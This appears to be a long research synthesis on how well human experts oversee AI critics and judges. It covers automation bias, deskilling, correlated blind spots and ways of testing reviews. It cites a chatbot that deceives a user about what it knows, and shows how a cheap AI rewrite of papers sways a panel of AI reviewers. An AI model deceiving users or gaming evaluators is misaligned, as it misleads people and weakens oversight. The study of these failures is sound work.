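This 2024 result comes from a model that received the program in a single prompt. Current AI code reviewers that can run code and search a whole project should miss fewer serious problems. Developers given the complete review found nearly everything on its list but finished no sooner, which gives some idea of what to expect from these newer tools. The experiment was also small. According to the study's statistical model, GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted problem, and Tufano and colleagues call for replications.

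Reviewers' attention can also narrow without AI. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 students and practitioners in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. In another, with 85 participants, existing review comments helped people find certain bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. A critic's list can therefore help reviewers find problems in the places it flags but make their review worse elsewhere.

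The same problem arises in medicine when an AI raises no flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, includes evidence that people reading mammograms were much less accurate when the AI missed a cancer.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion

In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians would follow bad advice from a chatbot. The 44 participants in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* were registered doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases for half the doctors, and gave the other half the recommendations unchanged.

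Physicians who received unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the flawed ones lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points in the cases they concerned. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice was probably larger.

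The trial shows that trained physicians do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, even when they can ignore it. It doesn't establish over-reliance, because every physician had access to ChatGPT and some might have missed the same diagnoses without it.

#### How much experience helps

Two imaging experiments compared readers at different levels of experience. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram, and some suggestions were deliberately wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the vessels as an aneurysm.

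| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with a right and then a wrong suggestion | Scans with an AI false alarm rated as clear, without and then with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

The aneurysm experiment is the better test of over-reliance because it compares the same readers on the same scans with and without AI. The least experienced readers did clearly worse with AI on scans where it raised a false alarm, while the most experienced rated just as many of these scans clear with AI as without it. But each percentage is based on only 30 ratings. Experience didn't make readers better at these scans when they worked alone, so it seems to have helped them resist the AI's false alarms.

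The mammography results are a reason not to assume that specialists are immune to wrong suggestions. Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared accuracy on mammograms with right suggestions to accuracy on different mammograms with wrong ones, so part of the difference may reflect errors the radiologists would have made anyway. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience did almost equally well, so a manager who looked only at those cases would miss differences in skill.

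Experts can also rely on AI too little. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A countermeasure that only makes experts more suspicious could therefore lead them to reject the AI's best advice along with its errors.

### Raters who doubted the AI and kept their scores

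Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 raters to record how far they trusted each judgement by EduPanel, an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on points such as accuracy, pacing and use of examples. The raters came from universities in Taiwan and all had a degree and some teaching experience, but they didn't always know the subject of the video. In one biology video, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI caught the mistake, while all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

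The raters first scored 12 videos on ten points each without AI. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could change their own scores. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but did not mention that the researchers had replaced some of its scores with false ones. The analysis used 26 of these false scores, each at least two points away from the AI's real score.

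Raters' average agreement was 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for the AI's sound scores. The AUC was 0.77, which means that a planted error received lower agreement than a sound score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That figure overstates how well reviewers would detect errors in practice, where they have to object to an individual score without a sound one beside it. Raters gave low agreement (1 or 2) to only 44% of the planted errors, and also to 10% of the sound scores. Detection rose with the size of the error, from 29% for scores two points off to 55% for scores four points off.

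Suppose an organisation used low agreement to decide which scores need a second opinion. The AI's real scores differed from the researchers' reference by two or more points in 8% of cases, which would mean 80 serious errors in 1,000 scores. At the raters' detection rates, they would object to about 127 of those 1,000 scores, catching 35 of the serious errors and missing 45. Their objections would be useful for choosing which scores to review again, but wouldn't be enough to make the AI's scores safe.

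#### What the few revisions mean

Raters revised only 21% of their own scores when the AI's score was a planted error, and 17% when it was sound. A rater who had given a video a 2 and then rejected the AI's 5 had no reason to change the 2, so the 21% figure does not show that raters failed to act on their doubts. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the false score and away from the reference, or about 11 of 312 ratings.

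The low revision rate also doesn't show that these raters would resist anchoring in ordinary use, because they had all committed to a score before seeing the AI's. People may defend a score they have already written down, so some of the raters' apparent independence could be reluctance to change their minds, which would also stop them from accepting good corrections.

Raters did become somewhat more accurate in the second round. On scores without planted errors, their average distance from the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. No group rescored the videos without AI, so scoring a second time could explain some or all of the improvement. The researcher who set the reference had also seen the AI's comments. The improvement shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against references made only from the raters' first scores.

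Dong and colleagues treat the raters' increased agreement with one another as independent evidence of a benefit. This is unconvincing, because people who move towards the same suggestion will agree more whether or not the suggestion is right.

### Countermeasures and their cost in time

The most direct way to protect experts' independence is to have them judge the item before they see the AI's view. The time this takes depends on the task. A physician who has read a case can write down a provisional diagnosis in a minute, but a code reviewer can't list the bugs independently without doing most of the review.

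The earlier illustrative example shows the difficulty. Each output had one error, and checking the critic's flags took 18 minutes. The last row below assumes that the expert first does a full unaided review, which finds half of the errors the critic misses, and then checks the flags.

| Way of working | Minutes per output | Recall | Errors caught per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 40 | 50% | 0.75 |
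| Critic, with no independent search | 28 | 60% | 1.29 |
| Critic, then a ten-minute search | 38 | 75% | 1.18 |
| Full unaided review, then critic | 58 | 80% | 0.83 |

Experts who do more independent work catch more errors in each output but finish fewer outputs. A full review before the expert sees the critique takes 20 minutes longer than the ordinary assisted review and adds only five points of recall. Doing this for one output in ten would raise the average review time to 40 minutes, eliminating the time the critic saves.

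Doing a full review before seeing the critic's flags is worth more if seeing them first makes the expert's later search less effective. The results of Tufano's experiment imply that developers found only about 14% of the planted problems GPT-4 had missed. At that rate, the ten-minute search in the example would bring recall to 66% instead of 75%. A full review first would then gain 14 points of recall for 20 minutes' work, or about 140 minutes per extra error found. That is still well above the 80 minutes per error an expert needs when working alone on new outputs.

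Tufano and colleagues recommend using the AI's review only after a manual inspection, and they acknowledge that this "will not save time". Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, point out that in human peer review, later reviewers or an appeal may correct a weak judgement only after it has begun to shape the decision. They propose independent checks before the judgement has any influence, but an AI verdict at the top of an expert's screen influences the expert immediately.

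Recording a judgement first doesn't guarantee that experts will look again when the AI disagrees. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output, and could then revise their ratings and confidence. They sometimes changed a rating after the AI drew their attention to a finding they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A confidence rating made after seeing the AI's output is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly someone checked the image.

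#### Making people stop and think

A less demanding approach is to keep people from accepting the AI's suggestion too quickly. Dong and colleagues cite an early test of this with crowd workers, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers tried designs that forced people to engage with a decision, for example by making them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion or wait for it to appear. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but people liked the most effective ones least.

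A fixed delay of 30 seconds before each of six flags adds three minutes to a review, more than the two minutes saved in the example. A single delay before the whole list adds less time but doesn't make the expert consider each flag separately. Experts who dislike the delay may also spend it doing something else.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more selective warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this randomised trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained serious planted errors for three of the cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a percentage and a traffic light for each case. The traffic light was based on ratings from three AI models from different families.

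The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Reading a coloured light takes seconds, so the gain could be well worth the effort. However, physicians still depend on AI to direct their attention. Three other models may easily detect an error that researchers inserted into one model's advice. But if all the models make the same error, the light will be green and physicians may look less carefully than they would have without it. Because the warning was combined, we also can't tell how much of the benefit came from the benchmark figure.

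#### Hiding the verdict

Another option is to show the AI's evidence and withhold its conclusion. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, this avoided the over-reliance that reasoning and verdicts caused, though every display made the crowd workers slower. A physician who has to read the evidence anyway may lose little time by reaching the conclusion unaided. This option may not work for a code critic, because the conclusion that a line contains a bug is the help the reviewer needs from it.

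*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for AI to explain a diagnosis to radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and the most appropriate reliance, according to HealthManagement's *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Reasoning may help specialists because they can spot a bad step, but it may mislead crowd workers who lack that ability. An organisation should test the display on its own experts before deciding what to hide.

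#### Searching the parts without flags

An unaided pass over the unflagged material deals directly with narrowed attention, but it takes the time that a hurried expert would most like to save. In the example, the ten-minute search takes a quarter of the review time and adds 15 points of recall. If the search became as weak as the results of Tufano's experiment imply, it would add only six points for nearly the same ten minutes of work.

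A sensible design would show the expert the unflagged parts first, then the flagged parts with their flags. The finding that reviewers catch more in the files they see first supports this order, but doesn't prove that it will work with a critic. If only flagged sections were missing from the first pass, the expert could tell where the flags were, so the tool should also hide some unflagged sections. The total time stays about the same if the expert would have searched the unflagged parts anyway.

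#### Planting false flags in the queue

An organisation can find out which experts approve everything by occasionally adding a flag it knows is wrong, as Riley and colleagues did with professional translators.

Suppose a careful expert accepts 20% of planted false flags and a careless one accepts 80%. If each checks ten, the careless expert has a 97% chance of accepting at least six, while the careful one has less than a 1% chance. At four minutes per check, the test takes 40 minutes of each expert's time. Spread over 100 outputs, that is 24 seconds per output, much less time than a second full review. Someone must remove the false flags before the review reaches the author of the work, and make sure an accepted one never leads to a change in real code or a patient's treatment.

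False flags only test whether experts accept wrong suggestions. To test whether they search beyond them, the organisation has to plant real errors that the critic doesn't flag, as Zouhar and colleagues did with damaged translations. The translators in that study seemed to grow warier afterwards, so planted errors may also make reviewers more alert. But if the planted errors are too frequent or too crude, experts may learn to distrust good flags or recognise the tests.

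#### When less human independence is worth it

Although independence and speed conflict, more human work isn't always better. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. AI support cut the reading by 44%, mainly because most mammograms went to one radiologist instead of two. AI-supported screening still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the standard group.

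Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The time saving therefore probably didn't come from overlooking many dangerous tumours, though the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. The trial is unusually strong evidence that specialists can find more cancers with less reading. But screening is one repeated task with a known outcome, and AI developers have had years to refine their systems for it. A team reviewing treatment plans or proofs would need its own trial before removing a second human opinion.

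### Losing skill through long use

These countermeasures assume that experts can still do the work unaided. If long use of AI weakens their skill, an independent review becomes less valuable each year but takes just as long.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after.

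The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study can't show that AI caused it. It had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI, so a change in patients or workload could have caused the fall. Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention when the marks they expected were absent. Sánchez concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

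A later study from Norway suggests the opposite. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

| Share of colonoscopies with such a growth | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
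|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the AI was gone, neither group differed reliably from its starting point. The apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared when the analysis accounted for differences between individual doctors, because those who did most of the later examinations had found more growths from the start. There was therefore no clear evidence that the less experienced doctors had learned from the AI or lost skill.

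For experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the largest plausible fall is from 28.3% to about 23%, slightly smaller than the fall in Poland. A decline as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely in this group, though a smaller one remains possible. The studies also counted different growths, and the Norwegian doctors may not have used AI for long enough to lose a habit. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed, too few to tell much about any of them individually.

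AI may even help beginners build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences between individuals could explain the result.

Colonoscopy requires fast visual attention, and the findings may not carry over to reading code or proofs. An organisation could check whether its own experts are losing skill by regularly having them review outputs with planted errors, without AI. Detecting a fall in recall from 50% to 40% would take about 385 planted errors in each round. With one error per output and 40 minutes per review, a round would use more than 250 expert hours. Planting four errors in each output would reduce that to about 64 hours, still too much for a small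 team. Such a team could instead have its experts do some of their ordinary reviews without AI, which keeps them in practice and produces reviews the team needs anyway.

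## Testing for blind spots the expert and the AI share

A second reviewer adds value only by catching errors that the first one misses. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors jointly miss 9% if their misses are independent. In general, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and φ (phi) is the correlation between the misses.

| φ | Errors both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
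|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% | 70% |
| 0.41 | 18% | 41% |
| 0.60 | 22% | 28% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 30% | 0% |

The two middle values come from the eight-dataset study by Shi and colleagues. They measured a φ of 0.41 between unaided people and an AI model, and 0.60 between two AI models from different companies. Their participants answered questions instead of looking for errors in a document, so the values are only a rough guide to how often an expert and a critic miss the same bug.

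A positive φ between the expert's misses and the AI's can have several causes. One is that some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and the expert and the AI each miss 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each then misses 30% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each half, 13% of errors get past both, compared with 9% if their misses were independent overall. That gives a φ of about 0.19. Correlation can also arise because the critic resembles the model it checks, because several critics resemble each other, or because people start to miss what the critic misses after reading its comments. Switching to another critic may help in the first of these three cases but does little in the last.

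### Critics that resemble the model they check

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

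A critic that compares an answer with its own will approve any mistake it shares. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers and the critic would have got 50 of those questions wrong itself. If the critic's wrong answer matches the chatbot's on 60% of those 50, it approves 30 of the errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would approve about 17.

Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated AI judges by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked them wrong when they solved questions it had got wrong. A real critic may do better than these judges because it can reason about an answer or look things up.

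Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that had to assess written answers without a key. They first needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reward two models for both being accurate. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option, based on the probabilities they assign to each option. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. For two models that are each 70% accurate on four-option questions, chance agreement is 52%, the sum of 0.7 × 0.7 (both right) and 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 (both picking the same wrong option). If the models agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA is 0.58.

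Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this preference was deserved, because accurate models also tend to resemble good judges. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

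#### Better models make more similar mistakes

Buying the critic from a different company may not reduce shared errors much. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' Helm data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two points more often than other comparable pairs. Accuracy mattered more, since a model one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed with others about five points more often. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

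Goel and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. But the study covered only multiple-choice tests, and all its models predate February 2025.

More recent evidence is consistent with this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that errors were more strongly correlated among highly accurate frontier judges than in its main group of ten judges, even when the frontier judges came from different providers.

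Shared training material is one plausible cause of shared blind spots. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes 59 questions about texts such as EU laws, where an official correction had changed the answer. Five models answered from memory. They often gave neither version, but when they gave one, it was the uncorrected version 45% of the time. All five were wrong on three questions. In one of these, about a rule on plastics that touch food, the models said a test was optional, although the corrected law requires it.

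A lawyer who learned that rule from the uncorrected text would make the same mistake without seeing an AI's answer. Having the expert judge independently of the critic can't remove a blind spot that both picked up from the same source.

### What a panel of critics adds

A team may try to compensate for one critic's blind spots by using several. The average correlation between errors in Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's group of ten judges was 0.21, and they estimate that the ten provided as much information as 3.5 independent judges. That matches the standard formula for *n* judges with average correlation ρ:

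n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones (10 ÷ 2.89), and a hundred such judges would be worth only 4.6. In up to 28% of the comparisons Hossain and his co-authors made between AI systems, one system looked significantly better when the judges were treated as independent, but the difference was no longer significant after allowing for shared errors.

The problem appears in specialist material too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't identify which one. On a set of graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude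 shared 12 confident wrong answers, too few to rule out coincidence.

Judges built differently can still fail on the same items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares chatbot-style judges with models built to pick a verdict. On 73 of 84 items where one specialised model was confidently wrong, the middle verdict of three chatbot-style judges gave the same wrong answer. On a set of medical answers, the chatbot-style judges repeated 56% of another specialised model's errors, about twice the 27.5% baseline.

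Asking one model repeatedly provides even less protection. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) asked twelve models the same questions repeatedly, with the answer options in different orders. Depending on the model, 12% to 27% of questions got the same wrong answer every time.

Some of these shared failures reflect hard or badly labelled questions. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on the same 38 items in one language task. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The paper warns that differences in difficulty could also produce this clustering. The judges may also all be right about an item if people mislabelled it.

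#### Similar comments and shared weaknesses

Multiple-choice tests show when two models give the same wrong answer, but experts usually receive written critiques. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated reviews of 60 papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR with the human reviews. AI reviews of the same paper had an average text similarity of 0.88, and human reviews 0.81, on a measure where identical texts score 1. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores.

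Similar wording is weak evidence that two reviewers miss the same faults, because their reviews can use the same phrases and still list different faults. In Baumann and colleagues' data, for example, Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers. The *Nature* peer review study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared criticisms more directly, by pairing comments from different reviewers of the same paper. Two AI models made the same criticism in 20.9% of pairs, and two human reviewers did so in 3.4%. Some of that gap is probably because each model was limited to five important points.

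Baumann and colleagues also found a weakness that several AI reviewers shared. They had an AI rewrite each paper for about $0.25, without any new research. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale across three reviewing models from two companies. The rewrites mainly changed the style, such as by adding words like "robust". One rewrite can therefore sway a whole panel of AI reviewers, whereas an author who misleads one human reviewer this way still has to get past the others.

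### People who start to miss what the AI misses

Shi and colleagues' study is the most detailed evidence on how AI help changes which errors people make. The researchers assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets, choosing datasets on which a trial model scored below 70% so that there would be AI errors for people to correct. Participants judged, for instance, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or whether claims about a culture were true.

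The 416 raters came from Prolific and weren't experts. They made 35,613 judgements. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's. The AI models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Without help, the human groups were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the human groups were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

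People were less accurate than either Sonnet or Gemini, but they were still useful partners. On seven of the eight datasets, they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did. In one group of household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted.

#### Two kinds of help

The researchers tested two forms of assistance:

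- **Candidate answers.** Sonnet ranked up to three possible answers and gave a short reason for each. Raters saw them in random order, without the ranking or Sonnet's confidence.
- **Subtasks.** Gemini split the item into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. In practice it left very little. On the dataset about cultures, it filled in 96% of the answers.

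The next table compares each assisted group with unaided people, first on items the assisting model got right when answering alone and then on items it got wrong.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change where the AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

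The average hides most of the change. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and wrong on 34.7%, so the overall effect of candidate answers was

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points

This matches the fall from 62.5% to 61.7%. For subtasks, 0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4 gives a gain of 2.0 points, which matches the rise to 64.5%.

If the purpose of human review is to correct the AI, losses on items the AI gets wrong matter more than gains on items it gets right, because its right answers were available anyway and only the human can correct its wrong ones. In every 1,000 items, unaided people corrected 127 of Sonnet's errors, while people who had seen its candidate answers corrected about 71. Subtasks cut the corrections of Gemini's errors from 132 to about 80.

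Applying the formula for joint misses to these percentages gives the correlation (φ) between people's errors and the AI's. Candidate answers raised φ between people and Sonnet from about 0.39 to 0.62, and subtasks raised φ between people and Gemini from about 0.41 to 0.68. With either kind of help, people's errors overlapped with the AI's about as much as two AI models' errors did with each other.

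#### How raters went wrong

In one conversation, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic. The chatbot replied that they were "statistically less likely" to have one, which assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the chatbot claimed to have no information about it. All three unaided raters recognised this second reply as deceptive. Sonnet labelled it truthful and gave the correct reading only as an alternative. Of the three raters who saw both of Sonnet's readings, two chose the wrong one.

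Offering alternatives seldom led people to the right answer in such cases. On the deception dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

AI help can also cause errors without making people agree with the AI. On a question about a Danish film director, Gemini had identified the right director, but the subtask display showed only intermediate questions. Three raters started from different pre-filled facts, and each named a different wrong director.

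#### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies on Prolific and can't establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. On some datasets the groups were also small. Both forms of help seemed to raise accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when laws or medical guidance treat groups differently, but only 13 people judged those items without help.

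The assisting models also had no web search, whereas on two datasets the AI answers used for comparison came from models that could search. Raters may therefore have received bad advice on items that the study counts as ones the AI got right. The lack of search may also help explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on questions that required web research.

The main pattern doesn't depend on one large dataset, though. In an analysis of individual raters that gave each dataset equal weight, accuracy on items the AI got wrong still fell by 12.6 points with candidate answers and 10.8 points with subtasks. The fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, which had separate groups of raters, also found the same kind of over-reliance. Experts may resist it better than crowd workers, but no experts took part.

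#### Why routing recovered so little

Shi and colleagues then tried to capture the corrections by routing, which had improved accuracy in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of human answers, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of people alone and AI alone. Even this figure overstates how well routing works, because they picked the best-performing routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

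Part of the failure comes from blind spots where the AI is confidently wrong. On 39 items about unsafe household tasks, people answered correctly but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so a router based on consistency kept the AI's answer. Another router chose by the content of the question. On the datasets about deception and unsafe actions, both routers missed the same roughly 59% of the available human corrections, compared with only 3% to 4% on the other five datasets.

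### Tests a team can run

#### Count the errors by who missed them

A team can measure shared blind spots with planted errors, or with real ones that specialists have confirmed. It runs the critic on every output, has some experts review them alone and others review them with the critic, then counts misses separately for the errors the critic caught and those it missed. These invented results are for 200 errors:

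| | 140 errors the critic caught | 60 errors the critic missed | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses by experts alone | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Misses by experts with the critic | 10 | 48 | 58 |

Experts' recall rises only from 70% to 71%, but the number of errors that both the expert and the critic miss rises from 36 to 48. The correlation between the expert's misses and the critic's rises from 0.43 to 0.74. If the tool proposes verdicts instead of flags, the team can compare accuracy on the items the AI got right with accuracy on those it got wrong, as Shi and colleagues did.

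The test must be large enough to include enough items that the AI gets wrong. Detecting a fall from 37% to 21%, as in the candidate-answer results, takes about 120 such items in each condition. If the AI is wrong on only a tenth of the work, a random sample would need 1,200 items to include that many. Selecting items the AI gets wrong takes much less expert time, though at 40 minutes per review, 120 items in two conditions still take 160 expert hours. The set also needs plenty of items the AI gets right, or experts will soon learn to distrust the tool.

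This test can't find errors that are missing from the answer key, and mistakes in the key can look like shared blind spots. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, when two AI judges both disagreed with the labels, a person judged the items again without seeing the labels. A team can do the same with any item that its experts and critic both appear to get wrong. The person rejudging it should not see the AI's answer either. Another AI is a poor substitute for that person because it may share the mistake.

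#### Choose the critic by its misses

A critic from a different model family removes the bias towards models from the same company, but not the errors that come from shared training data. A different brand name also doesn't guarantee a very different model. The team should run each candidate critic on the team's own set of known errors and compare which errors each one misses.

A less accurate critic may be the better choice if its misses overlap less with the experts' misses. Suppose experts miss 30% of errors. One critic also misses 30%, and its misses correlate with theirs at φ = 0.60. Another misses 40%, but the correlation is only 0.20. Experts and the first critic together miss 22% of the errors, while experts and the second miss 16%. These figures assume that experts review independently and then accept every correct flag, so the real difference could be smaller. The second critic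 may also raise more false alarms, which take time to check.

*JABER* (2026) proposes a more flexible way to check labels, which estimates both whether a label is correct and whether the judges share a bias, then uses those estimates to decide whether another check is worthwhile. Such a method still needs some trustworthy human judgements, because agreement among judges can't reveal an error they all share.

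#### Keep some reviews unassisted

Without a control group that doesn't see the critique, a team can't tell whether experts miss the same errors as the critic because those errors are hard to find or because the experts read the critique. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of Shi and colleagues' comparison. The team can then test the countermeasures to anchoring in the same way, to see whether experts again catch the errors they missed because of the critique.

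Small differences in data collection can reverse the result. At first, Shi and colleagues' unaided groups had about seven answers per question on one dataset, compared with three in the assisted groups. Larger groups vote more accurately, so this made unaided people look better than they were. On another dataset, the software discarded 26% of unaided answers because of their formatting but almost none from the subtask group. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset. A team should use the same number of reviewers in each condition and check every discarded response.

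An unassisted expert can still share the AI's blind spots because of their training or outdated sources. Some of the control reviews should go to people with a different background, such as a statistician for a clinical paper or a security engineer for ordinary application code. They may catch errors that the usual experts and the AI overlook, but will probably miss others that only someone who knows the field would spot.

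#### Use checks that don't depend on a model's opinion

Running code, verifying a formal proof or opening the current version of a law gives a result that doesn't depend on what the expert or the AI believes. Baumann and colleagues consider AI suitable for tasks such as spotting invented references, because a person can quickly confirm the result. These checks can also save expert time, because reviewers don't have to argue about whether a test failed.

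Each check covers only what someone specified. If a model misreads a request for the ten newest records as the ten oldest, and writes both the code and the tests, the code will pass. Someone who hasn't seen the code should write at least some of the tests from the original request. A formal proof can also be valid but prove the wrong statement, so an expert still has to check that it proves the intended one.
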